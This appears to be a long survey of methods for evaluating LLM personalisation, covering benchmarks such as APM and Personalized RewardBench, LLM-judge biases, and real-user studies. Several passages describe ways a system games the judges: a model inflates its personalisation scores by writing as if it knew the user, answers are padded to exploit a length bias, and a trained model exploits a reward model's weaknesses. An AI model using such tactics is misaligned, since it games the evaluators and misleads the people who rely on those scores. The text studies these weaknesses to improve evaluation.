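Spohn and colleagues, who built the APM benchmark, measured how highly an LLM judge rates answers that sound personal but were written without any information about the user. They had the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 requests in three ways: with no special instructions, with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, and with an instruction to be warm. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, also answered the requests. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated every answer for general quality and for personalisation. It rated personalisation three times: with no user information, with a random list of traits, and with an invented persona.

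| Answers | General quality | Personalisation, no user information | Personalisation, list of traits | Personalisation, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, acting as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

(The scale supposedly ran from 1 to 10, but averages below 1 mean that the judge sometimes gave 0.)

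When the judge had no user information, the model raised its score from 1.90 to 8.89 by acting as if it knew the user. Such a judge can only assess how personal an answer sounds. Pretending helped much less when the judge had a list of traits or a persona to check against, but the scores still rose from 4.87 to 5.48 and from 0.81 to 1.78. General quality fell, so better answers can't explain the increase. However, general quality does seem to affect personalisation scores, because the larger model outscored the smaller one on all three versions of the test, although neither had any information about the user.

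### How a random mapping cancels the judge's bias

In APM, the judge rates one style at a time, such as how elaborate or casual an answer is, without seeing the user or rating personalisation. The user's preferences then determine whether that style counts for or against the answer.

The benchmark has ten user traits and ten response styles. In the main test, each user has one trait, such as enthusiasm, or its opposite. A language model rewrites ordinary requests to show that trait, and the rewritten requests form the user's history. A hidden table links each trait to a randomly chosen style and randomly sets whether users with that trait like or dislike it. Spohn and colleagues drew ten such tables, so a system can't succeed by relying on stereotypes. It has to learn the links from 4,000 simulated training users' scores, then apply them to new users whose traits it infers from their prompts.

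A user's weight for style j, and the reward for an answer y, are:

wⱼ = Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ × aᵢ

reward = Σⱼ wⱼ × Jⱼ(y)

Here aᵢ is +1 if the user shows trait i, −1 if they show its opposite and 0 otherwise. Jⱼ(y) is the judge's rating of the answer for style j.

Spohn and colleagues prove that a system that ignores the user history has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge's biases. The theorem has two conditions. Every entry in C must average zero over the random draws, and C must be independent of the users' traits, the requests and the system's answers. The proof takes four steps:

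1. Substituting the weights into the reward gives a sum of terms Cⱼᵢ × aᵢ × Jⱼ(y), one for each combination of style and trait.
2. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each term can be averaged separately.
3. Because C is independent of everything else in the term, the average of the product is the average of Cⱼᵢ times the average of aᵢ × Jⱼ(y).
4. The average of Cⱼᵢ is zero, so every term is zero, and so is their sum.

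Suppose the judge gives every long answer 8 for elaborateness, and two users have weights of +1 and −1 for that style. A system that writes the same long answer for both gets rewards of +8 and −8, which average 0. If the judge were stricter and gave long answers 5, the rewards would be +5 and −5, and the average would still be 0. Suppose instead that a personalised system writes a long answer for the first user and a short one, rated 3, for the second. With the original ratings, its rewards are +8 and −3, which average 2.5. Adding one point to all of the judge's ratings would change the rewards to +9 and −4, with the same average.

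A system that ignores the user's history can still fail the independence condition. During training, it could learn the hidden table and then infer a user's trait from the wording of the new request alone. Its answers would then depend on C, so the theorem wouldn't apply and its expected reward could be above zero. This would still be a real form of personalisation.

The zero is also an average over many tables, so a generic system can score above or below it on any one table. Spohn and colleagues tested the principle on the answers in the table above. They had the judge rate each answer on the ten styles, then reversed each rating with a probability of one half. A reversed 8 becomes a 3, so the neutral score is 5.5. All four sets of answers scored between 5.40 and 5.52, including those by the model that acted as if it knew the user.

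### What systems learned from short histories

Routing was the most successful method in the study. A small classifier reads the user's past prompts and predicts which style instruction, such as "be persuasive", to give the main model. The researchers compared the resulting answer with an unpersonalised answer from the same model and counted wins and losses. With Qwen3.5-27B, routing had 1.79 wins for every loss, or 64% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Two methods that retrieved information about similar users had ratios of 1.16 and 1.17, or about 54%. Comparing two unpersonalised answers gave a ratio of 1.04, close to the theoretical value of 1.

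An oracle that received the user's true preferred style had a ratio of 2.88, compared with 1.79 for routing, which had to infer the style from two past prompts. The gap is due to this inference, and it narrowed with more past prompts. Routing's ratio was 1.52 with one prompt and 2.21 with four. With 500 training users instead of 4,000, its ratio was only 1.23.

Even the oracle lost about a quarter of the comparisons that weren't ties. Spohn and colleagues note that some requests, such as short factual questions, leave little room for style, and that a generic answer sometimes happens to suit the user. The model may also have followed some style instructions badly, or the judge may have misread the results.

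### What the theorem does not secure

The theorem would hold even if the judge gave random ratings, but excellent personalised systems would then average zero, just as generic ones do. So although the theorem prevents undeserved credit for generic systems, personalised systems only get the credit they deserve if the judge rates each style accurately. If the judge rates answers as more elaborate just because they are longer, a system can earn reward by padding its answers for users who like elaborate ones.

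The same judge, gpt-oss-120b, also supplied the training scores, so a system could learn to produce answers it rates as gentle and do well even if readers would disagree. Spohn and colleagues selected this judge partly because its ratings for following a style and for avoiding that style moved in opposite directions, which is a test of consistency. They didn't compare its ratings with those of human readers.

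The users are also simpler than real ones. Most have a single trait, and the language model that wrote their prompts made it obvious. The phrase "nervous about" was more than 6,000 times as common in anxious users' prompts as in those of users with other traits. Real histories contain fainter and more mixed signals. However, the way real people write may predict some of what they like to read, and an assistant that used this connection sensibly would get no advantage in APM, because the random table removes it.

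APM's reward also has no term for correctness. Routing lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 81.0% to 70.5%. A user might not accept that loss to get a preferred tone, so a full evaluation would also have to measure general quality.

### Pairs meant to differ only in personal criteria

Personalized RewardBench, by Ma and colleagues, is designed to hold general quality constant, as PersEvalBench's matched pairs were. It has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from LaMP-QA, where a user's criteria are the needs they mentioned in a longer explanation of their question. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, using up to ten of the user's related earlier posts. The prompt for the better answer listed the user's criteria as points to cover, while the prompt for the worse one presented them as things the user did not want to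 see.

When a test compares a personalised answer with a generic one, a judge can pick the right answer just by rewarding explicit mentions of the user's past. This design makes that less likely, because both answers may contain such mentions.

Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers had Gemini rewrite those the annotators found unsatisfactory. The table gives the average for the better answer, then for the worse one:

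| | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.99 / 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.98 / 4.50 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.97 / 4.30 |
| Personal criteria | 4.84 / 1.46 | 4.88 / 1.44 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

The two answers differ by more than three points on the personal criteria and by less than one point on everything else. Ma and colleagues conclude that both have similarly high general quality and differ only in how well they meet the user's needs.

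They then asked 17 general-purpose reward models and LLM judges to pick the better answer in each pair, without showing them the user's earlier posts. The highest accuracy in any subject area was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that current models struggle with personalisation, but without those posts the models had nothing to personalise with. If the answers differed only in personal fit, a model that hasn't seen the posts should be right about half the time. An accuracy of 76% is well above that, which means the answers also differ in ways that don't depend on who the user is.

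### Why models without a profile beat chance

Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to overlap between one user's criteria and what most people want. In their example, a doctoral student who is bored with their research asks, "should I tell my supervisor?" One of the student's criteria is communicating with the supervisor. The better answer recommends a frank conversation that proposes a new direction. The worse one suggests changing the focus of the research and never addresses whether to tell the supervisor. Almost anyone asking that question would prefer the better answer. The example is the first item in the society and culture section, not one specially chosen to show the overlap.

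This is likely because the worse answers are written under an instruction to avoid the points in a person's explanation of their question. Those points often describe what the question is about, so an answer that avoids them can miss the question.

Even a small remaining gap in general quality can identify the better answers, because their ratings are so close to the maximum. On arts questions, for example, the better answers average 4.94 for factuality and the worse ones 4.55. If every rating were a 4 or a 5 and the two ratings in a pair were independent, 94% of the better answers and 55% of the worse ones would have a 5. The better answer would have the higher rating in 0.94 × 0.45 = 42% of pairs and the lower rating in 0.06 × 0.55 = 3%, with the rest tied. An evaluator that picked the more factual answer and guessed when they tied would be right about 70% of the time. The models' accuracies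 on the same questions ranged from 48.5% to 72.4%.

The true advantage could be smaller, because a few very low ratings would produce the same averages with fewer pairs affected. The annotators also rated general quality and personal criteria together, so an answer that ignored the user's needs may have seemed less helpful, or even less factual, than it was.

Style also partly reveals which answers are better. Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to recognise the better answers without using their content. One used only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of", and the other used features such as sentence length and punctuation. They were between 61% and 65% accurate, which the researchers consider too low to be a useful shortcut, but this is well above 50% and only about 11 points below the best model.

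A further check suggests that the reward models weren't relying on wording. When another model paraphrased all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points. However, for three of the six models, the accuracy before paraphrasing differs from the main results by five points or more, so the check needs repeating.

Gemini may also lead the other models partly because it wrote the answers. The prompt for the worse answer kept Gemini from covering points it might otherwise have included, so the better answer is probably closer to what Gemini would write without restrictions.

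### Why the profile made scores worse

The benchmark tests personalisation only when the evaluator has information about the user. When Ma and colleagues added the user's earlier posts to the prompt, accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to a mismatch with training, because ordinary reward models learn from pairs of requests and responses, not from lists of old posts. The posts are also about other questions, so they mostly distract the model unless it can work out what they imply about the current one.

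The researchers then trained a separate model on LaMP-QA's training questions to predict a user's criteria from the question and the user's earlier posts. When they passed the predicted criteria to the reward model, it was again at least as accurate as it had been without a profile, and often more accurate.

With the true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 98% to 99% of cases. The test pairs made this easier, because one answer in each pair was written to meet those exact criteria and the other to avoid them. Still, the result means that the main difficulty is working out what the user needs, rather than checking whether an answer provides it.

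The recovery doesn't prove that the earlier posts helped. A model trained on thousands of questions could learn which criteria usually go with a question about a supervisor or a holiday, whoever asks it. Ma and colleagues don't report a run in which this model was given only the question, or the question with another user's posts. If accuracy stayed the same in such a run, the gain would have come from predicting what people generally need.

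Reward models trained on individual preferences gave mixed results. The experiment covered five training methods in three subject areas, with and without information about the user. Adding this information raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for models built on Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 5 of 15 for those built on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The smaller models often did better without the information than the larger ones did with it. Under the Bradley-Terry method, for example, the smaller model scored 71.2% on lifestyle questions without it, while the larger one scored 60.3% with it. A higher score on this benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily indicate better use of information about the user. The rise or fall in accuracy when that information is added is more informative.

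### Whether the benchmark predicts results in use

Ma and colleagues also tested whether six of the reward models led to better answers. In one test, a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In the other, the researchers trained the small model to write answers that the reward model scored higher. An LLM judge with the users' true criteria then rated the resulting answers.

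The benchmark's ranking of the six reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in the first test and 0.37 with their ranking in the second. The researchers compared this with PersonalRewardBench, an earlier, similarly named benchmark, whose correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. The researchers say PersonalRewardBench consists of questions from Chatbot Arena and PRISM that a filter selected as suitable for personalisation.

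Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will perform in practice, but they compare only six models, which is far too few to support that. A random ordering of six would reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that each accuracy rests on roughly 1,000 pairs per subject area, which makes each model's position on the benchmark more certain but doesn't make up for the small number of models.

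One model has a large effect on the correlations. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the six models, including 48.5% on arts questions, yet it came second in both tests of practical use. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The benchmark may predict practical use well with this one exception, or adding another model might change the ranking again.

The tests of practical use also share the benchmark's questions and criteria, so they measure whether a reward model that recognises these criteria also selects answers that meet them, not whether users would be more satisfied. In the training test, four of the six reward models left the small model with a lower rating on arts questions than it had before training. The test omitted the usual penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, so some of the results may reflect how easily the small model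 could exploit a reward model's weaknesses rather than how well the reward model had captured anyone's preferences.

### Scoring answers that had no user data

Much of the uncertainty about Personalized RewardBench comes from missing comparisons that would be easy to run. The simplest is to score answers written without any user data on the same scale. In LUNAR, a benchmark of synthetic app histories by Zhang and colleagues, a score of 2 out of 5 is meant to indicate a generic answer. The researchers checked this with 19 models, whose average scores ranged from 1.81 to 2.27 without user data and from 1.81 to 3.90 with the full histories.

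The comparison also suggests that LUNAR's coverage score depends more on general quality than its depth score does. Without user data, depth scores stayed between 1.78 and 2.01 for every model, while coverage scores ranged from 1.84 to 2.55, presumably because more capable models include more of the points that any traveller or hotel guest would need. A raw coverage score therefore favours capable models even when their answers aren't personalised.

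Subtracting each model's score without user data removes that advantage:

| Model | Without user data | With full history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 2.25 | 3.90 | 1.65 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 2.19 | 2.85 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.03 | 2.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0.00 |

GLM-4.7-Flash scored higher than GPT-4o-mini when both had the user's history, but GPT-4o-mini gained slightly more from it. The difference in gains is too small to matter here, but it shows how ranking models by raw score can give a different order from ranking them by how much they benefit from user data.

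The gain can still be inflated. A judge that is biased toward explicit mentions of the user will raise the score with the history but not the score without it, so subtracting one from the other doesn't remove the bias.

### Running the test without memory

A related control checks whether a system could pass by guessing. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 synthetic users, with two tests for each preference. The recall test is a direct question about the preference, such as whether the user has seasonal allergies. The behaviour test is a request that the preference should affect but that doesn't mention it, such as planning a spring picnic.

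The researchers gave four models the recall questions without any conversation history, and the models passed between 0.4% and 2.7% of them. By type of preference, the pass rate ranged from 1.2% for preferences that go against stereotypes about the user to 9.0% for emotional ones, where a sympathetic guess is sometimes right. These rates are a useful baseline, since a memory system that passed 9% of the emotional questions would be doing no better than a model with no memory.

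Many of the questions seem to have "yes" as the answer, so Feng and colleagues go too far in concluding that they can't be answered by guessing. In three of the five published examples, including "Do I have seasonal pollen allergies?", a model could pass by agreeing. The low pass rates probably mean that models without a history decline to guess. A system with a long history might be more likely to say yes, even if it had not stored the relevant fact. Adding questions whose correct answer is "no" would reveal this.

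The behaviour test compares the system's answer with one from the same model without memory. A judge reads both and decides whether the system's answer takes the preference into account in a way the other doesn't. In the main test, labels showed the judge which answer was written with memory, which could have biased the verdicts. When the researchers hid the labels in 200 cases, 95% of the verdicts stayed the same, and the rest changed equally in both directions.

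The study doesn't estimate how often an answer passes by accident. One system, Zep, recalled only 2.3% of the preferences that users had revealed in passing, yet it passed 10.8% of the corresponding behaviour tests. It may have retrieved some facts during the behaviour tests that it couldn't retrieve for a direct question. Or irrelevant memories may have changed its answers in ways that sometimes happened to fit the preference. If accidental passes account for most of the 10.8%, they would also account for a good part of the 42.7% that the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved on the same tests. Repeating the tests with another user's history would directly measure the rate of accidental passes.

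### Scoring a response against another user's preferences

A stranger can also help to test the evaluator. Take two users who ask the same question, and score the response written for each of them against both users' preferences. With the numbers from the example of users A and B at the start, where A valued response 2 more and B valued response 1 more, the scores are:

| | A's preferences | B's preferences |
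|---|---|---|
| Response written for A | 8 | 4 |
| Response written for B | 5 | 9 |

The responses average 8.5 for the users they were written for and 4.5 for the other user, so the benefit of matching is 4 points. A system that gave both users the same response would have identical rows, and its benefit would be zero, however good the response was.

General quality cancels out because it affects a response's score for both users equally. Suppose the response written for A contained an error that lowered its scores by four points, to 4 and 0. The two averages would drop to 6.5 and 2.5, but the difference between them would still be 4. APM's random signs also cancel out general quality, because every preference is as likely to count for an answer as against it.

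Under LUNAR's scoring guide, the judge only imagines a version of this control. The judge considers whether the advice would still hold if another person's data replaced the user's, and if it would, the answer can score at most 3 for depth. But the judge must guess what the other person would need, and may decide that an answer is unique to this user because it quotes their flight number. Zhang and colleagues could replace the guess with a measurement, because their 150 users ask about the same six subjects, such as flights and hotels.

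The choice of the second user affects the result. If A and B want nearly the same thing, even a perfect system will show almost no benefit from matching. Pairing users at random gives a fair average for the population, while pairing users with opposite preferences makes the test more sensitive. The request also has to make sense for both users, or the mismatched response will score badly for reasons unrelated to preference.

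A judge that favours explicit mentions of a user's profile can still skew a test that swaps users. A response that begins "Given your interest in machine learning" matches A's profile and not B's, so that phrase alone can make it score higher for A. One remedy is to remove such phrases from both responses before scoring them. Another is APM's approach, in which the judge rates the response without seeing any profile and a formula then applies the user's preferences. APM's approach is easy to use for styles such as length or formality, but hard to use for needs such as fitting a trip around a child's school day, which a judge can't assess without knowing about the child.

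## What agreement with human raters shows, and what only the user can tell

Many 2026 benchmarks report that their LLM judge agrees closely with human raters. Other studies from the same year find that judges predict the target user's own verdict little better than a fixed guess. Both findings can be right because the benchmarks' raters were not the users whose preferences the judge was supposed to represent.

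Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, report one of the high figures. They tested chatbots on requests from URS Bench, a 2024 collection of queries from real people, and gave the judge a user profile with each response. Nine graduate students then compared pairs of responses, and the judge agreed with their majority in 90.1% of cases. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, tested agents that carry out tasks on a phone, such as booking the user's usual restaurant. Their judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the items in its checklists. Two studies from earlier sections contain similar checks:

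| Study | Raters | What they decided | Agreement with judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (URS Bench) | Nine computer science graduate students | Which response is more personalised and useful, given a profile | 90.1% | 0.80 |
| Ning and colleagues (iPrefBench) | Human annotators | Whether a recorded attempt at a task met each item on a checklist | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| Balepur and colleagues (tests without users) | One of the authors | Which suggestions are better tailored to a profile | 93.3% | not given |
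| *From Feelings to Metrics* (original coding problems) | Six graduate students | Which answer suits a described persona | 89.5% | 0.78 |

### Agreeing on the criteria

In each of these checks, the raters and the judge worked from the same kind of written information, such as a profile, a persona or a checklist. High agreement means they applied the information in the same way, not that it matches what a particular user wants.

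Suppose a set of written criteria picks the response the user prefers in 65% of pairs. A human rater and an LLM judge each apply the criteria correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with each other in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of pairs. But the judge agrees with the user in only 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 63.5% of pairs, and would reach only 65% if it never misapplied the criteria.

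The URS Bench check could easily hide a gap like this. A language model wrote the profiles from people's posts on the social network Bluesky, while the queries came from URS Bench's contributors. No real person both fit the profile and asked the question, so nobody could say which response they would have preferred. In a separate audit of 50 profiles, 88.2% of the claims had support in the person's posts. If some of the other claims are false, they would mislead both the students and the judge without lowering their agreement.

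Some of the pairs may also have been easy to judge. The students compared responses that two small models gave before and after fine-tuning, which raised the models' average scores by up to 0.8 and 1.7 points out of 10. They also chose the response that was "more personalized and useful", which combines personal fit with general quality.

The iPrefBench figure is good evidence on a narrower question, whether a judge can check an agent's actions against known answers. The benchmark has one fictional user, Jordan Avery, whose phone history contains 3,051 events. When Jordan asks for a table at the usual restaurant, the agent can find the restaurant in the history but has to ask for the time and the number of guests. The judge receives the intended answers and screenshots of what the agent did, then checks whether the booking matches, so there is little room for disagreement.

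Human reviewers had already decided what Jordan wants, which is the harder question. They edited the history wherever evidence of a preference was weak or mixed, until it supported a clear one.

The benchmark also shows how much a user's history can leave out. In 59% of its 130 tasks, at least one detail is available only from the user. The best agent asked for 44% of these details. When the researchers added a step for clarifying questions before each task, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85% of the details instead of 26%, and fully completed 54% of tasks instead of 39%. However, more than half of its requests were then unnecessary or repeated. An evaluator without a designer's answer key would have the same problem as the agent, because it couldn't know, for example, how many guests were coming unless it asked.

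*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) uses invented users to test agents that browse the web. A program gives each user a fixed taste, such as a favourite genre of book, and repeats it over several browsing sessions. The judge's preference score credits an agent for inferring the right genre even if it never reaches a suitable page. If people agreed perfectly with the judge about whether the agent had found the planted preference, we still wouldn't know whether a reader would be happy with the book.

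### Judging for someone else

*From Feelings to Metrics* compares easier and harder versions of the rater's task and also surveys 51 mostly technical users. Of these, 82% said they had tried out models informally, which the study calls "vibe-testing", and 86% had found a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. One of the most common methods was to try tasks from their own work, so users were personalising what they asked the model as well as how they judged its answers.

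The researchers built an automatic version in which a language model rewrote coding problems as a particular persona might ask them, and LLM judges compared two models' answers from that persona's point of view. Rewriting the problems could reverse the result. For a beginner persona, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B only 3% of the time on the original problems but 77% of the time on the rewritten ones.

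Six graduate students then checked a sample of verdicts from the same procedure, using two other pairs of models:

| Who agreed with whom | Original problems | Problems rewritten for the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Two people | 94.4% | 40.0% |
| A person and an LLM judge | 89.5% | 50.0% |

On the original problems, raters can often choose between answers by the persona's description, since the novice wants detailed explanations and the advanced developer wants concise, technical answers. LLM judges preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-4o in 9% of cases for the novice and 88% for the advanced developer, so a rater could mostly apply a simple rule about style. When the request states what the persona wants, both models can try to provide it, and the rater has to decide which did it better. Annotators said this was hard when the request involved technical preferences they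 didn't share or fully understand, such as a particular analysis of an algorithm's speed.

*From Feelings to Metrics* treats the results on rewritten problems as inconclusive, which is reasonable because only eight of the 32 sampled comparisons involved them. The researchers had also selected comparisons on which at least two LLM judges agreed, so the agreement between judges is artificially high. Still, the verdicts with the least human support are those on the rewritten problems, which produced the study's most striking reversals.

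### A system that passed its tests without users

Balepur and colleagues evaluated MyScholarQA, a system that answers research questions with long, cited reports, first with synthetic users and then with real ones. The system reads papers the user has chosen and writes a profile of the user's knowledge, research methods, writing style, audience and opinions. For each question, it then proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics. The user can correct the profile and choose which actions the system should take.

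For the first evaluation, the researchers built synthetic users from computer scientists' published papers and paired them with questions from an existing benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge. For the best model, it rated 97% of the profile statements as consistent with the cited papers. It chose personalised actions over generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the actions. The system's reports ranked first or second on four of five measures against other research tools, including products from OpenAI and Perplexity.

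The judge also agreed well with one author, who rated 30 to 50 examples for most measures. The team revised the judge's prompt whenever agreement fell below 70%.

But five real users who tried an early version liked the personalised and generic actions about equally, at roughly 60%. Five people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap from the judge's verdict of more than 90% is large. The judge could recognise which suggestions the system had tailored to a profile, but people didn't necessarily want them.

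The main user study involved 21 computer science researchers who already used tools of this kind. Each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview. They reviewed their profiles, chose actions and rated the resulting reports, explaining their reasoning aloud. They made 1,044 judgments and were satisfied in 73% of them.

An author read all the judgments and sorted the complaints into types. These are the nine most common:

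| Part of the system | Complaint | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 28% |
| | Applies a statement to all of the user's work when it fits only some | 18% |
| | Presents a convention of the whole field as personal | 13% |
| | Draws a false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12% |
| Actions | Too narrow | 44% |
| | Strays from the question | 24% |
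| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38% |
| | Wrong style or format | 25% |
| | Ignores part of an action | 23% |

Balepur and colleagues say that their earlier measures could detect none of these errors, which slightly overstates the case. One measure checked whether reports followed the chosen actions, and another checked whether an action contradicted the question. These checks cover problems similar to two of the complaints, but they are less strict. An action could stray from the question without contradicting it, and a report could follow an action in general while missing a requirement the user cared about.

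Some less common complaints depended entirely on the user. Participants objected to true profile statements about parts of their papers they didn't care about. They also rejected actions because they doubted the system could carry them out. Comparing the text with the papers would not reveal either objection.

Participants also disagreed with each other about how the reports should highlight personalised passages. One wanted whole sections highlighted, another only key numbers, and a third only evidence. A single written criterion for highlighting would have been wrong for at least two of them.

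Few other studies could have discovered problems like these. Balepur and colleagues found 43 papers at ACL 2025 with "personalization" or "personalized" in the title. Of the 31 that introduced a method or evaluation for personalising models, only two included tests with real end users. One asked eight people to describe themselves and rate the answers they received, and the other collected satisfaction ratings from 1,233 users of a tool that recommends research papers.

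Only ten of the 31 papers both used an LLM judge and checked its reliability. The survey's main text lists 17 papers with a judge and 18 with synthetic users, but its appendix lists 18 and 14. The survey would have missed relevant papers that used other words in their titles, so its figures are approximate, but the shortage of real users is clear.

### Whether a judge could have predicted the complaints

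The researchers next tested whether LLM judges could find the nine errors when their prompts defined each one. In this experiment, described earlier, none of the four judges beat a program that always answered "liked". Giving the judges fewer examples or removing the definitions didn't help much.

This is a poor result for the judges, but a judge with low accuracy can still provide useful information. Suppose liked outputs are twice as common as disliked ones, as in the test, and a judge correctly identifies 65% of the liked outputs and 60% of the disliked ones. Its accuracy is (60 + 2 × 65)/3 = 63%, which is below the 67% for always answering "liked". Yet its kappa is 0.23, and it finds more than half of the disliked outputs, whereas always answering "liked" finds none.

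The samples were also small. The published percentages imply that participants made the rarest of the nine complaints 18 times, which gives a test set of about 54 outputs. On a set that size, a judge would need to be right about 80% of the time to beat 67% convincingly in a single test. The researchers also corrected for running many tests, which raises the required accuracy further, so their experiment could have missed a moderately useful judge.

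Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt or judge might do better. They suggest training reward models on data from real users.

### Learning from users' choices about memory

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* takes this approach. Its 87 participants compared responses written with and without their own memories. To supply the memories, they ran a prompt in their ChatGPT accounts that extracted a profile and a list of recent queries, then added events from the past month. For each query, a search selected nine memories for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 to use. Participants rated their preference on a five-point scale.

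One participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The response with memories scheduled the main session for noon, which the profile listed as the participant's most productive time. An annotator with the profile might well have chosen this response, but the participant rated the generic one "much better". Another participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting. The memories included a plan to watch a Spider-Man trilogy, and this participant slightly preferred the response that used it.

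After quality checks, the researchers kept 821 judgments. Participants rated the responses about the same in 148 of them, had a slight preference in 382 and a strong preference in 291. The researchers trained and tested their model only on the strong preferences, because participants were more consistent when they repeated those judgments.

The model works in four steps:

1. A language model reads batches of ten comparisons, including the participants' choices, and proposes criteria that could explain them.
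2. It merges similar proposals into a short list. In one run, this produced 12 features, such as length, number of headings and unwarranted assumptions about the user.
3. For a new pair of responses, a language model or a simple count measures each feature. Most features compare the response with memories to the one without.
4. A logistic regression combines the features into a prediction:

P(user prefers the response with memories) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

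Each x is a feature, and the weights w and the constant b come from the participants' choices. The researchers tested the model on people whose choices it hadn't seen in training, with these results:

| Method | Accuracy on strong preferences |
|---|---|
| Skywork, a standard reward model, given the memories | 52.9% |
| Always choosing the response without memories | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 58.1% |
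| GPT-5.2 as judge, given written criteria | 59.6% |
| Trained model, memory features only | 62.5% |
| Trained model, other features only | 67.0% |
| Trained model, all features | 72.8% |

The untrained evaluators had the same bias towards personalised responses that Zhang and colleagues found. GPT-5.2 chose the response with memories in 67.2% of pairs, while users chose it in 45.0%. Skywork chose it in 81.1% of pairs when its prompt contained the memories, but in only 19.6% when it didn't. The responses were the same in both cases, so the memories in the prompt caused the change. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 with little reasoning, and a newer model or more reasoning might give better results.

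The trained model's 72.8% is clearly better than the 55.0% baseline, but that baseline is easy to beat. Users' choices depended heavily on which model wrote the responses. In the test pairs, users mostly preferred the version with memories when Claude wrote it and the version without when Gemini did. GPT-5.2's pairs were almost evenly split. Based on the reported figures, a rule that considered only which model wrote the responses would be right in 187 of the 291 pairs, or 64.3%, which is 8.5 points below the trained model. The trained model may also have learned to recognise the writing models indirectly, since the two features with the largest weights were headings and length.

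The trained model also applies the same weights to everyone, so a response scores higher for having headings even if the target user dislikes them. Information about the user enters only through features such as whether the memories are relevant and whether they justify the response's assumptions. The model has learned how people in general like an assistant to use personal information, not any individual's standard. This makes it useful for new users, because they don't have to rate anything first.

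### What asking users can miss

Studies with real users also have weaknesses, including small samples. The 1,044 judgments of MyScholarQA came from just 21 people, and judgments by the same person tend to be similar. If differences between people accounted for a tenth of the variation in satisfaction, the judgments would provide about as much information as 177 independent ones. The margin of error around the 73% would then be between six and seven points, instead of just under three. The participants were also all computer science researchers using one system, so other users might have different complaints.

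A study's instructions can affect participants' answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* told participants that the responses differed in how they used memory, which may have made them focus on personal details more than they normally would. The study also covered only single responses, and users may judge a remembered detail differently when it comes up in every conversation.

A user's rating may also be a guess about future value. MyScholarQA's participants expected the system to save them time, but the interviews couldn't establish whether it would. The actions they chose partly reflected what they thought the system could do. One participant avoided complex actions until the system had shown it understood the basics. Others trusted it too much. When the report contained no highlighted text for an action, some assumed the relevant information didn't exist, though the system might have failed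 to find or mark it.

Participants' pay is a fairly small obstacle. At $30 to $40 an hour, the 21 MyScholarQA interviews of 90 minutes each cost about $950 to $1,250, or roughly a dollar per judgment. The 87 half-hour sessions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cost about $600 at $14 an hour. Researchers' time is a larger obstacle, since someone from the team attended every MyScholarQA interview. A developer can rerun an LLM judge after each change to a system but can't easily repeat 21 interviews.

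Privacy is harder to deal with. Yang and colleagues cite the risks of collecting personal browsing histories as a reason for using synthetic ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left full conversation histories in participants' own accounts, told ChatGPT to omit names and employers, and let participants edit their profiles. Its data-release rules also exclude any comparison where removing identifying details would change the reason for the preference. These precautions are sensible, but they can remove the most personal cases, where knowing the user may matter most.

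### What longer studies could add

Balepur and colleagues recommend following users over time and recording how long their tasks take and which citations they click. A longer study could test whether the system saves time as expected and whether people's ratings change as they learn what it can do. It could also record which profile statements users correct and whether the same mistake returns a month later.

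Users' behaviour is easier to interpret if they get each version at random. With the user's consent, an assistant could answer some requests with memory and others without, then record how often the user corrects the answer. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in corrections from 30% to 25% of requests would require about 1,250 requests in each condition. A hundred users could supply these by making 25 requests each, although the study would need somewhat more if each person's requests tended to have similar outcomes.

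Fewer corrections could mean that the answers have improved or that users have stopped bothering to correct them. Researchers would need to ask some users to find out which.

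## Harms that a preference score leaves out

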